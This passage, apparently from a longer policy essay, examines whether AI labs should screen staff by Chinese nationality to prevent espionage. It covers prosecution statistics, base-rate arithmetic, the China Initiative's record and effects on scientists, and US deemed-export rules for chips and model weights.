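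In *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018), the law professor Andrew Kim looked for signs of such bias in a sample of 136 cases, with 187 defendants, from 1997 to 2015. All were brought under the Economic Espionage Act, the 1996 law used against Ding. People of Chinese descent made up 17 per cent of defendants up to 2009 and 52 per cent afterwards. The rise alone is weak evidence of bias, because Chinese theft may have grown too. The case outcomes are more telling, as prosecutors failed to prove spying or another serious crime against 21 per cent of the Chinese defendants, compared with 11 per cent of those with Western names.

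If prosecutors required equally strong evidence before charging anyone, cases against both groups should fail at about the same rate. A higher failure rate among Chinese defendants suggests that prosecutors charged them on weaker evidence. However, witnesses and documents in China are hard to obtain, and some defendants leave the country before trial, which could also explain the gap. Kim also had to guess ancestry from names, so he could not separate Chinese citizens from Chinese Americans. The sample is small enough that a few cases either way would change the gap noticeably. His study is a good reason to distrust raw counts of charges, but it does not measure the true rate of theft in any group.

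The status of a case can also change over time. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against the Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, and cannot file the charges again, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. Much of the delay came from disputes over how to serve a summons on a foreign company, so the outcome is weak evidence of whether the company was guilty. A list of accusations compiled in 2020 would have included the case, while a list of convictions would not. Lists of convictions can also become outdated, since Ding's seven espionage convictions lasted less than seven months.

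The data also omit real spies, so hawks are right that the number of convictions understates the amount of spying. Companies may settle a theft quietly to protect their reputation, intelligence agencies may watch a spy instead of arresting them, and the most skilful spies never appear in any dataset. But the missing cases might involve any nationality, and investigators are least likely to notice spies from groups that nobody watches.

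### Five spies among 3,000 employees

Even if a lab knew the true rates, a fairly accurate review would mostly flag innocent people, because spies are rare. This is called the base-rate problem. Suppose a lab has 3,000 staff, five of them spies, and reviews everyone. The review catches 80 per cent of spies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent people. Both percentages are invented and optimistic. The review would catch four spies and flag about 150 of the 2,995 innocent employees, so a flagged person would have only about a 1 in 38 chance of being a spy.

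Nationality can improve those odds. Let 600 of the staff share a nationality whose members are ten times as likely to be spies as everyone else. If the rate among the other 2,400 is r, then 2,400r + 600 × 10r = 5, which puts about 3.6 of the spies among the 600 and 1.4 among the rest. (The fractions are averages over many such labs.) The lab could then choose among these policies:

| Policy | Spies caught or removed | Innocent people flagged or excluded | Spies left |
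|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 3,000 | 4.0 | 150 | 1.0 |
| Review 600 people at random | 0.8 | 30 | 4.2 |
| Review only the 600 who share the nationality | 2.9 | 30 | 2.1 |
| Exclude those 600 | 3.6 | 596 | 1.4 |

If the lab can do only 600 reviews, choosing by nationality catches more than three times as many spies as choosing at random. A flagged person's chance of being a spy also rises, to about 1 in 11. So opponents who say profiling can never work are wrong about the arithmetic, at least on these assumptions. The result depends on the invented ratio. With a ratio of six, as in Nowrasteh's figures for foreign birth, the targeted review would catch 2.4 spies, and with a ratio of two it would catch only 1.3.

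Exclusion looks much worse. It removes 0.7 more spies than the targeted review, but 566 more innocent people lose their jobs. Even in a group with ten times the usual rate of spying, more than 99 in 100 members have done nothing wrong. A review also lets the lab correct mistakes by looking again at the people it flags, while applicants rejected for their nationality get no second look. If a second, independent review were as accurate as the first, it would reduce the 154 people flagged in the lab-wide review to about 11, including three of the spies.

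If spies go where the secrets are, a lab would do better to choose its 600 reviews by access. Suppose four of the five spies are among the 600 people with access to model weights or the most valuable training methods. Reviewing those people, whatever their nationality, would catch 3.2 spies, slightly more than the review by nationality, and would flag about the same number of innocent people. This assumption is no better established than the tenfold ratio, but a lab can act on it directly because the lab decides who has access.

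The National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, made a similar calculation in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a study for the Energy Department. It imagined 10,000 employees, including ten spies, and a polygraph more accurate than the research supported. If the test were set to catch eight of the spies, it would also fail 1,598 innocent people. If it were set to fail only about 40 people in all, it would miss eight of the spies. The council concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough to rely on for screening government employees.

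Its imaginary polygraph flagged 16 per cent of innocent people, over three times the 5 per cent in the lab example. Nobody knows the false-alarm rate of a contacts review. Such a review relies on judgement about ordinary facts such as visits home, and immigrants have more of these to explain, so the rate for them could easily be higher than 5 per cent. At 16 per cent, the targeted review of the 600 would flag about 95 innocent people to find the same 2.9 spies.

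### When spies adapt

A spy service can also get around a fixed rule by recruiting people the rule doesn't cover. Suppose the service behind the 3.6 spies in the watched group learns of the targeted review and recruits half of them from outside the group instead. The review now catches 1.4 spies and misses 3.6. If the service recruits all of them from outside the group, the review catches none, while a review of everyone would still catch four. If the lab instead excludes the watched group and the service replaces every recruit it loses, the lab will have five spies again and 596 fewer innocent employees.

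Supporters of nationality rules can answer that recruits are not so easy to replace. Beijing has less leverage over someone with no family in China, would have to pay more, and runs a greater risk that the target will call the FBI. If it replaced only one in three of the spies it lost, exclusion would leave the lab with 2.6 spies instead of five. This is a reasonable point, and it means the rule would do some good even against an opponent that recruits replacements.

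How much good screening by nationality does depends on how hard Beijing finds it to recruit people who aren't Chinese, and it has some experience of doing so. John Rogers, a former Federal Reserve adviser, Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, and Ron Hansen, a former Defense Intelligence Agency officer, are Americans who were convicted in cases involving Chinese intelligence. Mallory and Hansen had debts or needed money, and money trouble would also have made Dalton, the imaginary engineer from Nebraska, a promising target. All three men had left government service or were close to leaving, so their cases are an imperfect guide to how a young AI researcher with valuable shares would behave. But they do show that a person can work for Beijing without holding a Chinese passport.

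A mathematical result supports spot-checking high-risk people more often, but less than in proportion to their risk. In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009), William Press considered an inspector who picks people at random and keeps no record of who has been checked. Picking people in proportion to their risk takes as long on average as picking everyone equally often, because the inspector keeps rechecking the same innocent members of the high-risk group. The search is shortest when people are picked in proportion to the square root of their risk, so a person with ten times the risk should be checked about 3.2 times as often.

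In the imaginary lab, finding a given spy would take an average of 3,000 checks if people were selected either with equal probability or in full proportion to their risk, and about 2,200 under the square-root rule. The gain is worthwhile but modest, even though Press assumed that the inspector knows the risks exactly and recognises every spy. His result fits random audits of file access better than a one-time review at hiring, where the lab keeps records and never needs to check the same person twice. It does show why a sensible programme would keep checking people outside the suspected group. Without those checks, the lab also could not find out whether the supposed difference in risk is real.

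### Whether profiling is fair

An innocent Chinese engineer can object that profiling holds her responsible for what strangers did. She cannot improve her standing by behaving well, since the lab chose to review her because of her passport. In the example, the 150 false alarms from the lab-wide review are spread across the whole staff, and each person has a 1 in 20 risk of being wrongly flagged. Under the targeted review, only the 600 Chinese staff bear that risk. Colleagues who learn that the lab examines only Chinese staff may start to treat all of them as suspects, including the 570 or so whom the review clears.

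The main reply is that institutions generalise about people all the time. Insurers charge young drivers more, although most will not crash in a given year, and clearance adjudicators consider the country where an applicant's relatives live. Frederick Schauer, a legal philosopher, argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that a sound statistical generalisation is not unjust merely because it is wrong about some individuals. Examining each person closely also relies on generalisations, such as the belief that people in debt are easier to bribe. Hawks can add that the possible harm is unusually large and that a few extra questions are a small burden.

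That reply is persuasive for a few extra questions but much weaker for heavier burdens, because a young driver who pays a higher premium still gets to drive. Schauer accepted that some accurate generalisations should be off limits, particularly about race, because people tend to give them too much weight and the burdens accumulate on a group that already faces suspicion. Unlike race, nationality is a legal status that connects a person to a state, but the two are hard to separate in practice. Kim relied on surnames, and an investigator working from a staff list has the same information.

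Nationality also becomes less useful as a lab learns more about a person. Before a lab knows anything else about Chen, his Chinese citizenship is some reason to ask about family, money and travel. Once it knows that his parents are retired, that he reports his trips and that his only income is his salary, his citizenship is much less useful for judging the risk he poses. It might still matter if he could be hiding something that the lab can't check. But then the reason for caution is the gap in the evidence, and the same gap exists for an American who spent the last decade working in Shanghai.

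A fairer version of profiling would therefore ask everyone with the same access the same questions and use nationality, at most, to decide how thoroughly to check their answers. Dalton would have to explain his debts, though Chen might still wait longer for a decision.

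## The China Initiative and what it did to Chinese-born scientists

The China Initiative was a US Justice Department programme against Chinese economic espionage that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. It initially focused on the theft of trade secrets, but prosecutors increasingly charged university professors over information they had left off grant forms. Critics of nationality-based vetting often cite the programme as a warning.

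### From trade secrets to grant forms

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative on 1 November 2018. In *Criminalizing China*, the law professor Margaret Lewis recounts that he said Chinese economic espionage was increasing rapidly and that "enough is enough". On the same day he announced charges against two chip companies, Taiwan's United Microelectronics and China's Fujian Jinhua, over memory-chip designs belonging to the American firm Micron. United Microelectronics pleaded guilty in 2020 and agreed to a $60 million fine. A judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in 2024.

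Sessions was responding to a real problem in a heated political climate. In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) trace the downturn in US-China relations to the 2016 presidential campaign, in which Donald Trump called China an enemy. They also accept that many American policies were responses to forced technology transfer and significant corporate espionage by China. Andrew Kim showed in *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* that prosecutors had turned their attention to Chinese defendants well before 2018.

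The move towards universities was partly planned. The department's goals for the initiative included a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", such as researchers in laboratories and universities whom it believed Beijing was using to acquire technology. In February 2020 FBI director Christopher Wray spoke of about a thousand investigations into attempted theft of American technology. In June he spoke of more than 2,000 investigations linked to the Chinese government. Lewis calls this a marked increase, but the June figure covers a broader category, so the FBI's caseload had not necessarily doubled in four months.

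Trade-secret law was hard to apply to university research because scientists publish most of it, so prosecutors found it easier to build cases on grant forms. Federal agencies ask applicants to list their other jobs and funding. A professor who leaves out a post in China may face a charge of making a false statement, or of wire fraud if the agency pays the grant. Neither charge requires prosecutors to prove that any technology reached China.

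Mistakes on such forms are very common. Physics Today's *US research enterprise seeks to retain leadership while upping security* (2025) reports estimates by Michael Shannon, a former government investigator who now works for a company that assesses research-security risks. He thought that 95 per cent of federally funded researchers have international connections and that 75 to 80 per cent have failed to report something. He considered most omissions fixable paperwork errors and only 3 to 5 per cent deliberate. If most researchers have left something out, who gets into trouble depends largely on whom the government chooses to investigate.

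John Yang (2026), in testimony to the House Select Committee on China, said the initiative had shifted from targeting people acting for the Chinese government to targeting people who merely had a "nexus to China". Andrew Lelling, a former prosecutor whose office had charged two of the best-known academics in these cases, similarly wrote in December 2021 that the initiative had drifted and lost some of its focus, and that the Justice Department should shut parts of it down.

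### What the cases add up to

The Justice Department never defined what counted as a China Initiative case or published a complete list. In March 2020 it released 39 examples, some of which predated the initiative, so reporters at MIT Technology Review built their own database from court records and the department's web pages. By December 2021 they had found 77 cases against 148 people. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted. Cases concerning "research integrity", the department's term for matters such as undisclosed foreign ties, rose from none of the new cases in 2018 to 16 of 31 in 2020.

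The conviction figure is a share of everyone charged, including people awaiting trial and people in China beyond the reach of American courts, so it doesn't mean that three-quarters of defendants were cleared. The high share of Chinese defendants doesn't prove bias by itself, because a programme about spying for China would probably charge many Chinese people even if prosecutors were fair. Chinese officials or citizens took part in about 90 per cent of the incidents on the Center for Strategic and International Studies' list. The collapse of so many research-integrity cases is better evidence that something went wrong.

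In August 2020 the Justice Department said that about 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that around 60 per cent of its trade-secret cases had some connection to China. These figures support its claim that China was the main source of such crimes, but they do not help to justify the cases against professors, most of whom it had not accused of either offence.

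Prosecutors did win serious cases. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, tried to obtain jet-engine technology from GE Aviation by inviting one of its engineers to lecture in China. The engineer cooperated with the FBI, which lured Xu to Belgium. In 2021 an Ohio jury convicted him of attempting to steal trade secrets and conspiring to commit economic espionage, and he later received 20 years in prison.

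### Three professors

Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a naturalised American, was among the most prominent defendants. Federal agents arrested him in January 2021. Prosecutors accused him of failing to disclose ties to China in grant applications and charged him with wire fraud, making a false statement and failing to report a foreign bank account (Yu, 2024, *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese*). Energy Department officials then told prosecutors that the department's forms had not required him to list the positions at issue. At the prosecutors' request, the court dismissed every charge on 20 January 2022. He later moved from semiconductor research to fluid dynamics.

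Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, was a Chinese-born Canadian citizen. Prosecutors charged him in February 2020 with hiding a post at Beijing University of Technology from NASA, which Congress bars from funding joint work with China. At his trial, an FBI agent admitted giving the University of Tennessee false information that linked Hu to China's military. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted Hu, ruling that no reasonable jury could find that he had meant to defraud NASA. The university, which had dismissed him, gave him his job back.

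Feng "Franklin" Tao, a chemical engineer at the University of Kansas, was the first academic charged under the initiative. Prosecutors said in August 2019 that he had concealed a position at Fuzhou University while working on federal grants. A jury convicted him in April 2022 of three counts of wire fraud and one of making a false statement. The judge threw out the fraud convictions that September because the government had received the research it paid for, and in January 2023 she sentenced him to time served. In July 2024 an appeals court overturned the remaining conviction by two votes to one. The majority held that his statement on a university form could not have influenced any funding decision the agencies were then considering. Tao had lost his job, and in 2025 he sued the university to get it back.

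Prosecutors did not accuse any of the three of passing secrets to China. A rule about Chinese nationals would not have covered Gang Chen or Hu, since neither held Chinese citizenship.

Some other disclosure cases involved serious deception. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese ancestry, had a contract with a Chinese university worth up to $50,000 a month and lied to investigators about his part in a Chinese talent programme. A jury convicted him in 2021. Song Guo Zheng, a medical researcher at Ohio State University, admitted lying on applications to obtain about $4 million in federal grants and received 37 months in prison. Their cases show that a hidden salary can be worth investigating even when the research is public.

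### The inquiries at the National Institutes of Health

Far more scientists lost their jobs through separate inquiries that rarely reached a court. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main federal funder of medical research. On 20 August 2018, ten weeks before Sessions launched the China Initiative, its director wrote to American universities about undisclosed foreign money, theft of intellectual property, and reviewers who shared confidential grant applications. The NIH then contacted universities about individual scientists, and the universities investigated their own staff.

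*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that disclosed National Institutes of Health (NIH) inquiries had involved at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions by July 2021. Of these cases, 90 per cent concerned money or activities in China, although the inquiries were not officially about China. In March 2023 Jeffrey Mervis reported in the journal *Science* that the total had reached 246 scientists, about 81 per cent of whom identified as Asian. He reported that 103 of the scientists had lost their jobs and that the NIH had barred more than a fifth from new grants for up to four years.

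Most of the cases involved a failure to disclose foreign resources, such as a grant, a laboratory or a second post. Some scientists had signed contracts that committed them to work in China for months each year while American taxpayers paid them to work full time in the United States. Investigators also identified reviewers who had broken confidentiality. But a university could dismiss someone, or accept a resignation, without publishing the evidence, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 103 had deceived their employers and how many had misunderstood a form. Universities that relied on NIH grants also had a financial reason to part with anyone the agency distrusted.

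### Departures and fear

Yu Xie and colleagues made the best-known attempt to measure how scientists reacted. They searched a database of scientific papers for people with Chinese surnames who first published from an American institution and later from one abroad. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' summary of the published results, reports 19,955 such departures between 2010 and 2021, with the annual number rising from 900 to 2,621. Departures grew by 75 per cent after the initiative began. The share who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48 per cent in 2010 to 67 per cent in 2021.

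Departures were already rising before 2018, so the programme can explain only part of the increase. If the 75 per cent increase compares 2021 with 2018, about 1,500 people left in 2018. That implies growth of about 7 per cent a year up to 2018 and 20 per cent a year afterwards. The acceleration is large, but it coincides with the pandemic, and Xie and colleagues had no comparison group, such as Indian scientists. They also reported the number of departures rather than the rate, and the number of Chinese scientists in America had grown too.

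They then surveyed 1,304 US-based scientists of Chinese descent between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 per cent had considered leaving the country. Among those with federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more. Most of them feared legal liability for a mistake on a form, a realistic fear given what had happened to Tao. Yet 89 per cent of all respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

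An earlier draft, *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), acknowledges that the survey used a convenience sample. Scientists who were frightened or angry may have been more likely to answer, so the percentages may not describe Chinese-born scientists in general. Many respondents who considered moving may also never do so.

### Research output and funding

Jia and colleagues used a stronger design to study the NIH inquiries. They compared 35,140 life scientists in the United States who had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all from other countries. They followed both groups from 2015 to 2021. This approach, known as difference-in-differences, removes any change that affects both groups equally.

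Citations fell in both groups because recent papers have had less time to be cited. The logarithm of average total citations fell by 0.87 in the comparison group and by 0.96 among scientists with China ties, a difference of 0.09, or about 9 per cent fewer citations. After adjusting for earlier productivity and other differences, Jia and colleagues estimated the loss at about 10 per cent. The number of life-science papers fell by only about 2 per cent.

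The gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic, and appeared at most institutions, including those with no publicly reported investigation. Fewer than three in ten of the scientists with China ties were of Asian heritage. Scientists of Asian heritage had about the same overall loss as the others but lost more citations on NIH-funded work.

The researchers could not tell whether the affected scientists were doing weaker work or whether others had become reluctant to cite it. They interviewed twelve scientists and heard about lost access to Chinese laboratories, students and equipment. The agency had suspended funding for two of the twelve for several years, and one had nearly closed a laboratory. Others had dropped Chinese partners as a precaution and moved to unfamiliar topics.

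Federal funding for scientists with China ties also declined. In *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared 6,926 US-based scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues with 13,685 similar scientists who had worked with other foreigners. After 2018 the group with China ties received 17.5 per cent less federal funding a year than the comparison group. By the end of 2021, 8 per cent of the group with China ties had stopped publishing, compared with 5 per cent of the other group. People of Asian descent made up 56 per cent of the group with China ties but 64 per cent of its members who stopped publishing.

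Many scientists changed topics, and those who did generally lost less funding. But changing topics did not protect scientists of Asian descent or those early in their careers, and in politically sensitive fields it was associated with even larger losses. Li and colleagues could not observe whether scientists with China ties applied for fewer grants or reviewers rejected them more often. Their measure of leaving science is less reliable in computing, because a researcher who joins a secretive AI company may also stop publishing.

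Reviewers' attitudes may explain part of the funding gap. Alexander Furnas and colleagues asked 7,154 US scientists to judge a grant proposal that had already passed peer review, and changed only the foreign partner's country. *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that 48 per cent of the scientists would fund it unconditionally if the partner was in Germany and 30 per cent if the partner was in China. Among 1,249 policymakers and foreign-policy experts, the figures were 68 and 28 per cent.

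Random assignment rules out the pandemic and other background changes as explanations for that gap. Most of the scientists who hesitated wanted safeguards, such as a guarantee that the partner had no military links, and only 4.5 per cent rejected the Chinese proposal outright. The gap also appeared among Asian American scientists. However, the experiment varied the partner's country, not the applicant's ancestry, so it is not direct evidence of prejudice against Chinese-born colleagues. It also cannot show that the China Initiative created the gap, because there is no earlier survey to compare it with.

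### The pandemic, China's pull and a chill that began earlier

Comparing scientists with China ties to scientists with other foreign ties controls for the pandemic only if it affected both groups equally. It may have hurt scientists who relied on laboratories in China more, because China kept its borders nearly closed until January 2023, longer than most countries. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, which suggests that the pandemic is not the whole explanation, but the size of the later effect remains uncertain.

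The timing also makes it hard to blame the China Initiative alone. Flynn and colleagues treated 2016 as the start of US-China tensions, and many of the changes they measured began around then. In their data, ethnically Chinese students became 15 per cent less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, and those who graduated became 4 per cent less likely to stay. Ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States became 8 to 11 per cent less productive and 10 per cent more likely to stop publishing.

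The effects reached people whom prosecutors were unlikely to pursue. These included ethnically Chinese scientists from third countries and people with Chinese surnames but Western given names, who were probably Chinese Americans. Chinese applications and enrolments fell more in Republican-leaning states. Flynn and colleagues conclude that perceived hostility frightened people more than formal rules did. If they are right, the initiative was one part of a wider change in mood, and closing it could not have undone all the damage.

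China was meanwhile becoming a better place to do science. Its government has run programmes to recruit scientists from abroad since 2006, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reported that the number of scientists in that study who returned to China each year rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. Larger budgets, prestige and better colleagues would have drawn some of them home without pressure from the FBI.

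Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, offers the most direct challenge to the idea that security policy broke up scientific cooperation. Foreign co-authors appear on a smaller share of China's papers than they once did, but mainly because research within China has grown so fast. Her rounded totals imply that the number of papers with foreign co-authors actually rose:

| China's scientific papers | 2018 | 2025 |
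|---|---|---|
| All papers | 604,000 | 1,310,000 |
| Authors in China only | 464,000 | 1,080,000 |
| With foreign co-authors | 140,000 | 230,000 |
| Share with foreign co-authors | 23% | 18% |

The share fell least in fields with military uses, such as computer science and engineering, and most in fields such as psychology and nursing. Deterrence should have produced the opposite pattern. But Wagner counted partners from every country, so her totals would not change if a Chinese engineer replaced an American co-author with a German one. Her results are compatible with heavy losses among the American scientists whom Li and colleagues followed.

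Together, these studies make it likely that political pressure harmed scientists with China ties. They do not show how much of that harm the China Initiative caused, and none measures how many thefts it may have prevented.

### Why it ended, and the campaign to bring it back

Matthew Olsen, the head of the Justice Department's national security division, closed the initiative on 23 February 2022 after a three-month review. In his speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022), he called it "not the right approach" and replaced it with a strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea. Steve Kwok of the law firm Skadden described the programme's record as mixed in *DOJ Steps Back From China Initiative but Remains Focused on China-Related Enforcement* (Kwok, 2022).

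Olsen believed that genuine security concerns had driven prosecutors, and he did not concede that they had been biased. He thought the mistake was to group the cases under one country's name, which had created a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to conduct connected with China, or viewed people with Chinese family ties differently. He added that lost trust could damage security, because the FBI needs help from the same communities that the Chinese government targets. In one case he described, Chinese agents brought a man's elderly father to the United States to warn the man that his family would suffer if he did not return to China.

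He also changed how the department would handle grant cases. Officials in Washington would supervise them and consider whether the researcher meant to deceive, whether the omission mattered, and whether it was connected to national or economic security. Researchers who voluntarily corrected their forms would be less likely to face prosecution.

Defenders of the initiative reply that Beijing's campaign is unusually large, and that a dedicated programme made prosecutors, companies and universities pay attention to it. Olsen himself agreed that the initiative had focused attention on the threat. Defenders can also point out that many universities had barely checked foreign ties before 2018. Shannon told Physics Today that institutions used to comply just by collecting disclosures, which nobody verified. On this view, the failed cases were a reason to train prosecutors better and choose cases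 more carefully, not to drop the programme.

In September 2024 the House of Representatives voted 237 to 180 for a bill to create a similar Justice Department programme called the "CCP Initiative", after the Chinese Communist Party. The Senate did not vote on the bill, and it lapsed when that Congress ended. House appropriators pressed for a revival again in 2025. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions called the China Initiative "now-discontinued" in its summary of a 2026 experiment by Furnas and colleagues.

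Scrutiny of scientists' ties has continued since the China Initiative ended. About 400 universities that receive more than $50 million a year from the federal government must now have a research-security office, Physics Today reported. When a form raises concern, officials often ask the researcher to end a collaboration or take more training, which is far milder than an indictment. Yet some Chinese-born professors told the magazine they had stopped applying for federal grants.

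The ban at the three nuclear weapons laboratories goes further. It covers citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea who are not US residents. In February 2025 about 60 non-citizens, mostly from China, lost access to the campus of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California and had to work in a building off site. One physicist could still run simulations there, but some colleagues no longer had the equipment for their experiments. The law allows waivers, but Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, said that in practice "that never happens".

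### Two earlier cases

Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist born in Hangzhou, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and worked on American military projects during the Second World War. In 1950 the government revoked his security clearance because it suspected he had been a communist. It ordered his deportation but kept him in the country for five years under close restrictions, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. In 1955 it let him leave for China as part of negotiations over captured Americans, and he later led China's missile programme.

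Nobody can know what Qian would have done if the government had left him alone. Still, his case shows that driving an expert away can deliver the expert's knowledge to a rival, a harm that lists of espionage convictions leave out.

Wen Ho Lee's case is closer to the problem an AI lab faces because it involved real secrets. Lee, a Taiwanese-born American citizen, worked on nuclear weapons codes at Los Alamos. Investigators suspected him of giving China a warhead design, and prosecutors charged him in December 1999 with 59 counts of mishandling restricted information. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count, the government dropped the other 58, and the judge apologised to him.

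Lee had copied a large amount of weapons data onto unsecured tapes, which any laboratory would have been right to investigate. Prosecutors never charged him with passing any of it to China. The government had conflated a serious breach of the rules with a spying theory it could not prove, and some officials who worked on the case said his ethnicity had influenced the investigation.

### How far the precedent applies to AI labs

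Hawks can fairly object that an AI lab has more to protect than most universities. Gang Chen, Hu and Tao worked largely on research meant for publication, whereas Linwei Ding stole Google's confidential chip designs. A lab that investigates bulk downloads is looking for the kind of conduct the China Initiative originally set out to punish, so the failure of the grant cases is no argument against such investigations.

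An employer's check is also much less severe than a prosecution. An employee who fails a contacts review does not go to prison, and a lab can respond to a doubtful answer by limiting the employee's access to model weights. But an employee has fewer protections than a defendant. Hu regained his job because the government had to prove its case in public and could not, whereas a lab can move an engineer to another team on much less evidence.

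The NIH inquiries are therefore a closer precedent for lab vetting than the criminal cases. A government agency raised a concern about a named person, and an employer that depended on the agency's goodwill decided what to do. The same could happen if officials sent AI labs recommendations about access, as Khawam and Schnabel suggest. A lab that wanted defence contracts would find such a recommendation hard to ignore, as universities did with letters from the NIH.

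The fear that spread through universities might be weaker in AI companies. Lab researchers do not apply for federal grants, and Times Higher Education reported that Silicon Valley often pays two or three times what Chinese technology companies offer. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that most leading Chinese-born AI researchers have so far stayed. Flynn and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sim and Hong, who found that the tensions led highly skilled Chinese immigrants in the American private sector to put more effort into their jobs. That might reflect fear of dismissal more than contentment, but it differs from the reaction in universities.

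A researcher who leaves an AI lab may do more harm than a departing professor, because much of the professor's work is already public. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Times Higher Education that returning scientists take "tacit knowledge" with them, such as a sense of which questions are worth pursuing. A vetting programme that drove out even a few people who know a lab's algorithmic secrets could cause the kind of leak it was meant to prevent.

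An AI lab could easily repeat the China Initiative's shift from investigating people's conduct to investigating their ties to China. Suppose a lab's security team starts by looking for suspicious downloads and finds few. The team still has to show that it is useful, and the forms on which staff report foreign contacts give it plenty to investigate. It would also find it much easier to prove that a researcher failed to report a dinner with a former classmate from Beijing than to prove that someone stole an idea.

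Olsen's rules for grant cases would adapt well to a lab's own policy. If Chen, the imaginary engineer with parents in Hangzhou, did not report a guest lecture there, the lab would first let him correct the form. It would then ask whether he had hidden the lecture deliberately, whether the lab would have changed his access had it known, and whether he had discussed anything secret. For the policy to be fair, the lab would have to treat an American colleague's unreported lecture in London the same way.

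## What US law requires and forbids

Export-control law can require a frontier lab to withhold information from a foreign employee because of that person's citizenship. But employment law can penalise the lab for treating people differently because of where they come from and, in some cases, because of their citizenship. Export restrictions mostly depend on a person's latest citizenship, not their birthplace, while employment law protects people more strongly against discrimination based on birthplace than on citizenship.

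### When a conversation counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of technology that has both civil and military uses. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), a company that releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The company can do this by emailing a design, explaining it in conversation, or letting the person inspect a machine that reveals it. The rule covers source code, which programmers can read, but not object code, which computers run.

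Before sharing something sensitive with an employee, a lab has to work through four questions:

1. Is the employee a foreign person? Citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum are not.
2. Which country counts as theirs?
3. Would the lab need a licence to send this information to that country?
4. If so, does an exception remove the need for one?

In an example from BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, an Indian citizen with permanent residence in Britain counts as British for export control purposes. By the same logic, an engineer who grew up in Nanjing and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian, even if her parents still live in Nanjing. Officials look at family, financial and professional ties only when someone's status is uncertain.

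These rules restrict sharing information and do not regulate hiring. The same guidance gives the example of an Indian engineer who used to work for an organisation on the US export blacklist. An American company may employ him if he has permission to work, and needs a licence only before showing him technology that it would need a licence to send to India.

### What makes AI technology controlled

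BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of sensitive goods, software and technology, which sets out the countries for which each item needs a licence. Most information not on the list can go to most countries without a licence. Published work is exempt, as is fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily share. A lab's unpublished training method gets neither exemption, but the lab needs a licence to share it only if some control covers it, however secret or valuable the method is.

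In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created an export control entry for unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (Faegre Drinker, 2025). In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this removed the entry for weights. Much of the argument about Chinese staff concerns weights, but a lab can now usually give a Chinese engineer access to them without asking the government.

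Other information in a lab, such as designs for advanced chips, may still need a licence. One rule in the eCFR, as it stood in June 2026, required a licence to send certain chipmaking equipment and technology to China but exempted deemed exports. Under that rule, a company could share the technology with a Chinese engineer in Oregon without a licence but needed one to send it to an engineer in Shanghai.

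Khawam and Schnabel argue in Just Security that some outputs of frontier models also count as controlled technology, depending on what they contain. A tester who asks an unreleased model how to make a chemical weapon may get an answer that the lab could not lawfully send to the tester's country. The lab cannot classify the answer before the model produces it, so the lab has to decide in advance who may run such tests.

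### Applying for a licence for one employee

Suppose Chen, the imaginary Chinese engineer on a work visa, needs chip designs that require a licence for China. His employer files an online application for him alone. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) asks for:

- copies of his passport, visa and work permit
- a letter that identifies the technology, the place where he will use it and exactly what he will do with it
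- a résumé with his birthplace, every citizenship he holds, his education, jobs, publications and military service, and an explanation of any gaps
- the company's technology control plan

The company can also mention Chen's family or property in the United States, which may help him. Officials use all this to judge whether he might pass the technology on. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review licence applications, and the stated policy is to approve them if there is no unacceptable risk of diversion and the company accepts the conditions. An approved licence lapses if his visa does. The company must report every year on his job and immigration status, and Chen must sign a promise not to share the technology without permission.

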